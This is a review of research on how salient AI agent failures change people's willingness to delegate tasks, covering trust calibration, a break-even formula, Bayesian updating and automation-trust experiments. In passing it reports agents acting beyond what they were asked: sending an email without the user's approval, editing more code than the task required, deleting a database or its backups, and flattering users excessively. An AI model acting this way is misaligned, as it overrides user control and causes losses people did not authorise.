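# How public willingness to delegate to AI agents shifts after salient agent failures

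## Delegation, trust and what counts as too much or too little

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out steps on its own to reach a goal a person has set. People now let agents write and run code, send email, book travel and spend money, and a self-driving car takes over a driver's work in a similar way. Some agent failures become widely known. Their effect on people's willingness to delegate matters because people might keep handing work to systems that are not reliable enough for it, or one alarming story might put them off systems that would have served them well.

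Research on trust in AI and delegation to it comes from psychology, computer science and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Writers in these fields use "trust in AI" to mean an answer to an opinion poll, a belief about one product, or the act of letting an AI do a task unwatched. A failure can change one of these without affecting the others.

### Agents and delegation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as AI models equipped with tools, such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer, that let them make plans and act on the world with much less human help. If a student asks a chatbot for a note to a professor, the chatbot only produces text, and the student reads it, edits it and decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the student's email account may send the note before the student has read it.

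In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates send an email using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

Users cannot always tell in advance whether an AI system will only answer a request or also act on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, notes that a single chat window can now cover everything from answering a question to acting unaided on the web.

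Delegation means giving a system authority to carry out a task, including some choice of how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this from merely splitting work into pieces, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. The element of choice is hard to remove. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) notes that people instruct agents in loose everyday language ("fix a piece of code") and the agent has to fill in the rest. The agent can therefore finish the task in a way the person would not have allowed.

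### Trust, reliance and general opinion

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person hands over or leaves unchecked. Lee and See link the two through a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

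Delegation also depends on people's confidence in themselves. In what *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls the classic view, people rely on a machine when they trust it more than their own ability. Someone who trusts a coding agent less after a failure may still use it because they trust their own coding even less.

Reliance also comes in degrees. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of partly automated driving, treats it as both keeping the system on and watching the road less, though a driver could keep the system on and still watch the road just as closely.

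In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants identified colours with help from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups never differed in the trust they reported, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on their behaviour.

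General opinion of AI is even less closely tied to behaviour. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated nine scenarios from different areas of life. For every extra point of trust in the agent for that task, on a five-point scale, people wanted it to do about 0.47 points more. Their general attitude to AI had no detectable effect after controlling for the other factors. These are stated preferences about imagined agents, so they cannot establish what people would do, but they suggest that someone's attitude to AI in general is a poor guide to how much of a specific task they would want to delegate.

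National figures also show people using AI despite low trust in it. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, found that daily use of chatbots among US adults rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026 while scepticism about AI continued. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), which draws on Census Bureau data from June 2025, put household use of AI to find information at 35% and the share of people who trust that information at 14%. A fall in public opinion of AI after an accident may therefore be weak evidence that people have stopped using it.

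### The parts of willingness to delegate

Willingness to delegate involves at least four decisions: whether to use an agent at all, for which tasks, with what permissions, and with how much checking.

How much people want to automate depends heavily on the task. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the average desire for automation was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted no automation at all in 32% of the mental health ratings, against 10% for travel. The permissions and checking people want vary separately from how much automation they want. Respondents also described in their own words how an AI should do a task. In 48% of the answers, they asked it to act or produce the finished work, in 66% they asked it to assist or work alongside them, and in about a quarter they asked for both. One respondent wanted an AI to work "autonomously, but I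 want to approve and review major changes".

A failure can change one of these decisions without changing the others. One experienced user in the study by Mittal and colleagues described an agent that had altered more code than the task called for. The user discarded the changes and redid the fix by hand. Afterwards, the user began to spell out the limits of each task and to review every changed line before accepting it, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet the user rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A count of active users would not have shown this large change in checking.

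Many coding agents also have an auto-approve setting, which lets them act without asking permission for each step. A user who turns it off after a failure delegates much less, but that change wouldn't show up in a count of users either.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Whether a change in reliance is good or bad depends on how reliable the system is. Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual vocabulary in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. (They also wrote of "abuse", by which they meant designers and managers automating a job without regard for how the people left in it will perform.)

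Lee and See trace misuse of automation to overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and disuse to distrust, where trust falls short of it. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers usually test for it by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on it. For agents, the useful definition of calibration is therefore the match between how much a person relies on a system for a task and how reliable the system is at that task.

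In Lee and See's account, a person can have about the right amount of trust in a system overall and still misplace it. Trust has high functional specificity when it tracks each function separately, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. It has good resolution when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust. Someone who trusts an agent that fails one time in ten about as much as one that fails one time in a thousand has poor resolution, which is a serious problem for risky tasks.

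Similar people can rely on automation too much or too little, depending on the set-up. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 briefly shown photographs, with help from an imperfect detector. When students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, they erred 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so over-reliance was the bigger problem. In companion studies, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own, and later chose whether their reward would depend on their answers or the detector's. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

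*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with help from current AI, also found both errors. Participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them on 1.7%.

### The break-even rule

Dzindolet and colleagues tie misuse and disuse to a simple standard: a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. For a single task this comes down to three quantities. Let B be the benefit of handing the task over, p the probability that the agent fails, and L the loss if it does. Delegation pays when

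B > p × L

and the highest failure probability worth accepting is

p* = B / L.

Suppose an agent saves 10 minutes on a task, and a failure would lose 2,000 minutes, roughly four working days. Then the break-even failure rate is p* = 10/2,000 = 0.5%, or one failure in 200. Handing the task to an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would be over-delegation, because each use saves 10 minutes but loses 20 on average. If the agent failed only once in 1,000 times, the expected loss would be 2 minutes, and a person who insisted on doing the task by hand would be under-delegating and losing 8 minutes each time.

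The outcome of this rule depends mostly on L, which depends more on the task than on the agent. Tomašev and colleagues contrast actions with lasting effects, such as deleting a database or sending an email, with reversible ones, such as flagging a database entry or drafting the email. If a backup lets the person undo the damage in 20 minutes, L falls from 2,000 to 20 and p* rises to 50%. Delegating to an agent that fails 2% of the time is therefore worthwhile only if there is a backup.

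Checking has a similar effect. Suppose a review takes 2 minutes and catches nine failures in ten before they do harm. Ignoring the time it takes to redo the work, the saving drops to 8 minutes and the average loss per failure drops to 200, so the threshold becomes 8/200, or 4%. With these numbers the best policy is:

- below about 0.11%, let the agent run unchecked, because the review costs more than it saves;
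- between 0.11% and 4%, delegate and check;
- above 4%, do the task by hand.

At a 1% failure rate, delegating gains a user 6 minutes per task if they check the agent's work and loses them 10 if they don't, so whether they delegate too much depends entirely on whether they check.

People seem to want more control over an agent when its actions are harder to reverse. The students who tried OpenClaw rated their trust in it, on a five-point scale, at 3.10 for the email and 3.80 for checking which version of an assignment to submit. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for the assignment, even though submitting the wrong version could hurt their grade. With the assignment, they could check the agent's answer before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the two tasks differ in several ways, so reversibility may not be the whole explanation.

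The rule is hard to apply, partly because B includes more than time. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who worried about losing fulfilment wanted less automation. Someone who enjoys cooking is not under-delegating by planning their own dinner. Estimating p is even harder, because few people use an agent often enough on one kind of task to know its failure rate. They have to infer it from the failures they notice or hear about, and it is difficult to know how much a single failure should change their estimate.

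### Suffered and reported failures

A failure is salient when it draws people's attention, either because they suffered it themselves or because it was widely reported. People who suffer a failure know what harm it did, what they had asked for, and roughly how often the agent had worked before. Those who only read about it usually learn of a vivid outcome but not how often the agent succeeded. They can still learn from reports about rare dangers that most users would never encounter themselves. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the sources of trust in people we have never dealt with, and suggest that similar indirect exposure can shape trust in automation.

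The salience of an agent failure is a poor guide to how often that kind of failure occurs. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study. They then showed each participant scenarios for five of 23 kinds of failure. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, though no participant had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Participants generally judged the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, so some of the worst failures may never become salient to the people they affect.

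The same study compared people who had experienced a given kind of failure with people who thought it plausible but had only read the scenario. Those who had only read about it rated it 0.60 points more severe on a five-point scale, and their willingness to delegate afterwards was 0.87 points lower. Mittal and colleagues connect this with the description-experience gap, people's tendency to give a rare risk more weight when they are told about it than when they learn of it through use. The figures probably understate how much experiencing a failure can deter people, because all the participants were frequent users and the sample therefore excluded anyone whom a bad failure had driven away.

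The evidence on how failures change delegation mixes these two kinds of exposure and measures different things:

- Laboratory studies of automation put people in charge of a system that fails in front of them, and measure trust and reliance as the session goes on.
- Experiments on algorithm aversion measure a choice between an algorithm's judgement and a person's, often after participants have seen the algorithm err.
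- User studies of AI agents measure trust, demands for approval and whether people catch mistakes.
- Surveys around self-driving car crashes, and polls around agent accidents, measure what people say after a failure that most of them only heard about.
- Robotaxi ridership measures whether people go on using a service.
- Usage records from coding agents measure permissions and supervision, including how often people auto-approve an agent's actions and how often they interrupt it.

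## How much one failure should change trust in theory

Someone overreacts to an agent failure if their trust falls further than the failure justifies. Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief as evidence comes in, gives a benchmark for how far trust should fall. Few people reason this way in practice, but without a benchmark nobody can tell whether a large drop in trust is justified.

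### Learning from one's own failures

Suppose a user knows nothing about how often an agent fails at some task, and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1,1) prior. The two numbers act as imaginary past results, one failure and one success, and the user updates by adding real results to them. After s successes and f failures, the failure rate to expect on the next task is

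(1 + f) / (2 + s + f)

A newcomer who has seen 4 successes should expect a failure rate of 1/6, or about 17%. One failure raises that to 2/7, or about 29%. A user who has seen 200 successes should expect a rate of 1/202, or 0.495%, and one failure raises that to 2/203, or 0.985%. The newcomer's estimate rises by about 24 times as many percentage points, but the experienced user's estimate comes closer to doubling.

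Whether either user should delegate after the failure depends on the break-even failure rate, which was 0.5% in the earlier example (10 minutes saved per task, 2,000 lost per failure). The experienced user's estimated failure rate was just under that and is now well over it, so they should stop delegating. (They could have built up their record on tasks with less at stake.) The newcomer's estimate was far above the break-even rate both before and after, so the failure should not change what they do.

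Withdrawal alone doesn't prove bias. The experienced user's decision to drop a tool that worked 200 times out of 201 can be correct, even if it looks like panic to an onlooker. The user would need 197 more successes to bring the estimated failure rate back down to 0.5%, but someone who has stopped using the agent gets none. If the failure was bad luck, a correct decision to stop can therefore leave a person avoiding a good agent for a long time.

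The right response also depends on whether the user can check the agent's work. With the 2-minute review from the earlier example, the experienced user's estimate is in the range where checking is worthwhile (0.11% to 4%) both before and after the failure. A user with that option should have been checking all along and should carry on as before.

Most people also start with some idea of how good an agent is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, describe a prior by the rate a person expects and by its strength S, the number of past results the belief is worth. If q is the failure rate the person expects at the start, the formula becomes

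(S × q + f) / (S + s + f)

Two people who both expect a failure rate of 0.5% can see an agent fail on its first task and correctly reach different estimates. If S, the strength of the prior belief, is 20, the estimate rises to 5.2%. If S is 2,000, it rises to only 0.55%. A researcher therefore can't judge whether either reaction is too strong or too weak without knowing S. One way to estimate S is to ask people beforehand what they would believe after a single success or a single failure. Biswas and colleagues used this method, but could derive a usable value from only 440 of 720 sets of answers.

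The formula also assumes a constant failure rate. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, and 200 successes with the old model are weaker evidence about the new one. When that happens, it can be reasonable to give recent results extra weight.

### What a news report adds

A failure reported in the news is much weaker evidence about an agent's failure rate than one that a person experiences directly, because so many people use the same agent. Suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a day. It would fail about 10 times a day if it failed once in a million tasks, and about 100 times a day if it failed once in 100,000. At least one daily failure is almost certain at either rate, so learning that one occurred gives a reader almost no reason to favour the higher rate. Even an agent that failed once in a billion tasks would have about a 97% chance of failing at least once a year.

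Readers could learn something about the failure rate if they knew how many similar failures had occurred and over how many tasks. Rogers (1997), who studied how people living near hazardous facilities perceive risk, cites the economist Viscusi's argument that people give a new risk event only fractional weight alongside all their other relevant experience. That weighting is close to what the Beta formula prescribes for one's own record. News readers can't easily apply the formula to other people's experience because they rarely hear about the successes.

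A report can still justify a large change in trust if readers learn of a kind of failure they hadn't considered, or of a larger possible loss. Suppose a user believed that an agent could destroy at most 2,000 minutes of their work, and then reads that one deleted the backups as well. If the possible loss is now 20,000 minutes, the break-even failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The user would then need an unbroken record of about 2,000 successes to justify delegation, up from 200, although their estimate of the failure rate hasn't changed.

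### When one agent's failure counts against another

An employer who catches one accountant in an error learns little about other accountants. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does, so when one copy fails at a task, others will often fail at it too.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with small open models that had to pick the true answer from two. They computed the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. It averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. For N forecasters with error correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

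N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the main experiment, the correlation ρ was about 0.70, so ten copies provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations.

Switching to another company's model gives less protection than one might expect, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar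 pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

These studies mostly tested models answering questions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five coding agents, using a range of underlying models, write programs to the same specification. They then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through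 three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs written by the same agent and 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents. But none of the programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial test failed on any of the random inputs, so a person who stopped trusting all coding agents because of this mistake would have been wrong about Codex.

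Models may also fail together because some tasks are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two models can agree more often than chance would predict just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Ron and colleagues repeated an experiment that Knight and Leveson ran in 1986 with 27 human programmers, whose programs also failed together far more often than chance would predict.

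For someone deciding whether to delegate, it may not matter much whether agents fail on the same tasks because they share training or because the tasks are hard. If an agent wiped a database while moving it to a new server, people have reason to watch any agent doing that job. They have much less reason, based on the correlations, to stop a different agent from booking train tickets. The correlations concern which tasks go wrong, and two agents can fail on the same tasks while having very different overall failure rates. Failure transfer, which means lowering trust in other AI systems because one failed, is therefore easiest to justify between copies of one model and between similar tasks.

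People carry beliefs about an AI system from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between tasks. When participants' estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over makes sense, but the right amount depends on how closely a system's performance on one task correlates with its performance on another, which users rarely know.

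### Why people might react too strongly

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An agent that deleted a company's data is easier to remember than a million uneventful tasks. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, note that news media cover rare or dramatic risks disproportionately, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much coverage each receives.

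Kasperson and colleagues' theory of social amplification also covers how news of an accident spreads. Journalists, activists, officials and friends each select, interpret and pass on part of the information, so concern can grow or shrink at every step. Kasperson and colleagues expect concern to grow with the volume of coverage, drama, public disputes between experts and the images that a story calls up. The response can then have further effects. They judged that the radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Operators also shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation. They also report that after Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin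 Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including cheese from French producers, fell by over 25%.

Kasperson and colleagues don't regard all this as error. They reject the idea that the public distorts a "true" risk, and argue that technical assessments leave out real harms such as lost confidence in institutions. That is a fair point about how an accident affects society, but it matters less to someone deciding whether an agent should sort their email, since most of those harms don't change the probability or size of their own loss.

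An accident can also alarm people because of what it suggests about the future. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, called this its signal value. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck that kills many people with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may cause little public concern because people feel they understand trains, while the reactor accident may lead them to think that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse will follow. Part of this difference is reasonable by the Bayesian standard. Long experience of trains gives people a strong prior, which one more accident barely moves. With a new technology the prior is weak, so the same evidence should move it further. People overreact when they treat an ordinary failure as a sign of a deeper problem.

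Another possible cause is negativity bias, which gives bad results more weight than good ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several experiments in which automation failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. That alone doesn't establish a bias, because a user who already expects success should react more to a failure. After 200 successes, the user with a Beta(1,1) prior should lower their estimate of the failure rate by about 0.002 percentage points if the next attempt succeeds and raise it by 0.49 points, about 200 times as much, if it fails.

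Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a way to separate the two. In their model, each success adds a weight w_s to a person's count of successes and each failure adds a weight w_f to the count of failures. Under the simple Bayesian rule the weights are equal. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who had worked with simulated drones that flagged possible threats, and most of them gave failures more weight than successes. In this model, experience doesn't correct the bias. If the drones succeed a fraction r of the time, trust eventually settles at

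r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

In one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, failures count 2.5 times as much as successes. At that ratio, a person working with a 90% reliable system ends up trusting it as if it were 78% reliable.

People may also expect machines to be perfect. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent never fails at this task, and otherwise holds the Beta(1,1) prior. After 200 successes, this user is 99.5% sure that the agent is perfect and expects one failure in about 40,000 tasks. A single failure rules out perfection and raises their estimate about 400-fold to 0.985%, the same as the first user's estimate. If this user made a mistake, it was being so confident before the failure, not reacting so strongly to it. An expectation of perfection could therefore produce the first failure effect, a sharp fall in trust after the first failure a person sees or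 hears of. With only the Beta(1,1) prior, the second failure would raise the estimate by almost as much as the first.

Failures on easy tasks may be especially damaging for the same reason. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it erred on an easy task than after it erred on a hard one. A human colleague who fails at something easy will probably fail at harder things too. This inference is less safe for AI systems, which can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones people find hard.

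### Why people might react too weakly

When failures are rare, most users can complete many tasks without seeing one. If an agent fails on 0.2% of tasks, about 82% of users will see no failures in their first 100 tasks (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). The other 18% will see a failure rate of at least 1%, so no user's record will match the true rate. A user who started from a Beta(1,1) prior would still expect a failure rate of about 1% after 100 successes, so a perfect record need not make users complacent. They become complacent if they take it to mean that failures don't happen.

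The best-known evidence that people do something like this comes from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). In the study, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles with small real payoffs. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and clicked them as often as they liked to sample the outcomes, then chose which one to play for real. Across six problems, the share choosing the option with the better average payoff differed between the two groups by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as if they overweighted rare outcomes, while those who sampled chose as if they underweighted them. This was an early demonstration of the description-experience gap.

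One of the problems resembles a decision to leave an agent unsupervised. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who had read the odds and 72% of those who had sampled outcomes. Among the samplers, all 12 who had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

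Small samples explain part of the gap. The typical student clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78% of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. According to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that this sampling error might be the whole explanation. On that view, students chose sensibly given what they had seen. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. If users of AI agents have just been lucky enough to see few failures, telling them the true failure rate should help. It may help less if they also discount rare failures that they know about.

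Hertwig and colleagues found that students who sampled outcomes before making a choice gave more weight to recent ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare failure usually happened a while ago, so this habit normally makes people underweight it. Just after a failure, it would make them overweight the failure, and their caution would fade as successes accumulated.

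People may also be slow to change their minds. In the experiment with the simulated AI, participants moved their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayesian updating required. Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that participants left their stated belief unchanged after 67% of the results. The changes participants did make were close to the Bayesian size on average. The researchers caution that an unchanged answer might hide a small change in belief or reflect rounding. They also found that participants were more likely to change their answer when a result was further from what they expected. A failure by a trusted agent is a large surprise, so it might change beliefs when ordinary results don't. The experiment can't show whether this happens with rare failures, because each participant saw only ten results per task.

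Social processes can weaken a response as well. Kasperson and colleagues note that smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt are serious risks that drew little public interest, and that direct experience of an activity such as driving can reassure people. Agent failures that cause small, scattered losses might get just as little attention.

### What each account predicts

A fall in use after an accident would fit several of these accounts. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how much experience people had beforehand, how long the fall lasted, and whether it spread to unrelated tasks.

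| Account | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Trust falls by more percentage points in people with little experience. People stop delegating when their estimate crosses the break-even rate. Reports of familiar kinds of failure have little effect. |
| Availability and social amplification | The reaction depends on the amount and drama of coverage more than on the failure rate, and fades once the coverage stops. |
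| Signal value | Small accidents cause strong reactions if the technology is unfamiliar or seems out of control. Similar accidents matter less as people come to understand it. |
| Negativity bias | Trust stays below the system's real reliability even after long use. |
| Expectation of perfection | The first failure lowers trust far more than the second, and failures on easy tasks do the most damage. |
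| Small samples and underweighting of rare events | Most users check less as successes accumulate. People who have only read about a rare failure are more cautious than regular users. |
| Recency | Use falls sharply after a failure and recovers after a run of successes. |
| Slow updating | Most people change nothing after a single failure, unless it surprises them. |

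## Laboratory studies of people supervising automated systems

Psychologists studied how people react to machine failures long before AI agents existed. In a typical experiment, a participant works with an automated controller or adviser that fails at moments the experimenter has chosen. The experimenter therefore knows the machine's true failure rate and can compare it with what the participant believes and does after each failure, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory.

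### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or set to automatic. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell substantially after each fault.

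Lee and Moray then built a model in which trust on one trial depends on trust on the trial before, the plant's output, and whether a fault occurred. In simplified form:

T(t) = φ × T(t − 1) + a × P(t) − b × F(t)

P is the output, and F is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The number φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of one trial's trust carries over to the next. If output stays the same, a single fault leaves trust lower by b at first, and by b × φ^k after k more trials. If φ were 0.9, a value invented for illustration, about half of the loss would remain after seven trials and about an eighth after twenty.

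Lee and Moray also proposed that operators weigh their trust in the automatic controller against their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined this idea in four experiments. In Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, operators used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and switched to manual control when the reverse was true.

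The same fault can therefore change one operator's preference but not another's. For example, if a fault lowers trust by 2 points, an operator who began with trust of 8 and self-confidence of 4 still prefers the automation, since trust remains higher at 6. An operator who began with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 6 now prefers manual control, since trust has dropped to 5.

Muir and Moray (1996) also used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and rejected it when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, so the most trusting operators were the least likely to notice a new fault.

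In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and got different results. Muir and Moray had argued that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. In the repeat, dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. This casts more doubt on the theory of how trust develops than on the claim that people use the automation they trust, which Lee and Moray's experiments also support.

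### Which errors do the most damage

In other experiments the machine only gives advice. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated detector. The students at first assumed that the detector was trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

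Explaining why the detector might err prevented much of this distrust, but students who received the explanation trusted and relied on the detector more even when it didn't deserve their trust. An explanation can improve people's calibration if it helps them predict which cases the system will get wrong, but one that only makes errors seem normal will raise reliance on good and bad systems alike.

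Some errors also reduce people's trust in a machine more than others. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) ran two experiments in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they were most likely to need its help.

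X. Jessie Yang, an engineer at the University of Michigan, has spent several years measuring how trust changes from one trial to the next. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle showed 75 adults a series of pictures, then asked them in each of 40 trials which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants first answered alone, then saw an automated aid's suggestion, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

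| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered participants' trust in the automated aid roughly three times as much as good advice raised it. Trust fell most when participants had the right answer and changed it on the aid's advice. It fell less when they ignored the bad advice and stayed right, although the aid had made the same error. Psychologists call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out. It could make people too relaxed about near misses, even though someone who catches an agent's mistake in time learns as much about its failure rate as someone who doesn't.

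### The usual path of trust after a failure

Trust rose 1 to 2 points after each success and fell 4 to 5 points after each failure, so about three successes made up for one failure. Trust should therefore rise with an aid that is right 90% of the time, which has nine successes per failure, and fall with one that is right 70% of the time, which has only 2.3. As a group, participants came to trust the more reliable aids more, with average trust by the last trial at 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

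Trust also levels off with experience. In the Beta model that Guo and Yang fitted to people working with simulated drones, one failure lowers trust by

T × w_f / (D + w_f)

where T is the person's current trust, w_f is the weight they give to a failure, and D is the total weight of everything they have experienced so far. Suppose that T is 0.8 and w_f is 50. If D is 100, a failure lowers trust by 27 points out of 100. If D is 2,000, the same failure lowers it by 2 points. Most of the participants' trust ratings did vary a lot early on and then settle.

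Experiments comparing first and later failures fit this pattern. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports that Nesset and colleagues found that trust in a robot fell most sharply after its first failure and less after later ones. This first failure effect doesn't require irrationality, because the formula produces it for anyone whose beliefs become firmer with experience. The risk is that settled beliefs respond slowly if the machine gets worse, which Guo and Yang's model assumes never happens.

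People differ widely in ways that average curves don't show. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while reporting threats in drone photographs. An automated detector announced "danger" or "clear" at the start of each of 100 trials and was right between 62% and 70% of the time. Participants could look at only one display at a time, so checking the photographs themselves took time away from the joystick task.

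Chung and Yang sorted participants by their trust ratings. The trust of 91 people followed the Beta model fairly closely. Another 25, labeled disbelievers, reported very low trust throughout, and the trust of the remaining 14 swung up and down. On average, disbelievers gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success, while the 91 gave failures slightly less weight than successes (1.88 against 2.21). A minority therefore produced the negativity bias in this sample's average, although Guo and Yang had found the bias in most of their 39 participants.

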